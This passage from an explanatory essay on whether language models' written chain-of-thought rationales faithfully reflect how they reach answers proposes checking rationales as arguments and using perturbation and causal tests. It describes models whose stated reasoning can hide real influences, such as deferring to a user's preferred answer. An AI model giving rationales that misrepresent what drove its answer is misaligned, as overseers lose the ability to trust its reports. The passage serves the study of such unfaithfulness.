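Rationales may still often be accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for misleading rationales on naturally worded questions, without planted hints, and found them, but rarely. It concludes that rationales are better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. If a model writes that it is choosing B because the user seems to prefer B, a reader has reason to doubt the answer, but the absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence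 that the user's preference had no influence.

It is safest to treat a rationale as an argument. A reader can check whether its premises match the question, whether each step follows, and whether the last step gives the stated answer, without assuming anything about how the model reached that answer. In the cafeteria problem, 23 − 20 + 6 = 9 supports the answer even if the model reached it some other way.

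This works best for questions that a valid argument can settle, such as those in arithmetic or formal proof. It works less well for questions of judgement, because a model may be able to argue almost as well for another answer, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did about the oil spill. For such questions, the reader can ask the model again with the options in a different order, without the user's opinion, or with different exemplars. If the answer changes, something other than the written argument was affecting it.

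A reader needs a causal test before treating a rationale as a record of how the model reached its answer. One could, for example, change the written 3 in the cafeteria problem to 5 and let the model continue. If it then answers 11, the answer depends on that number. If it still answers 9, it may have corrected the error or never used the step, and one would need further tests to find out which.

Developers can make a model's answer depend on its written steps by having the model write them as a program and taking the program's output as the answer. The program still may not show why the model wrote those steps and not others. Finding what influenced that choice requires varying the possible influences, so a test can reveal only those that someone thought to vary.
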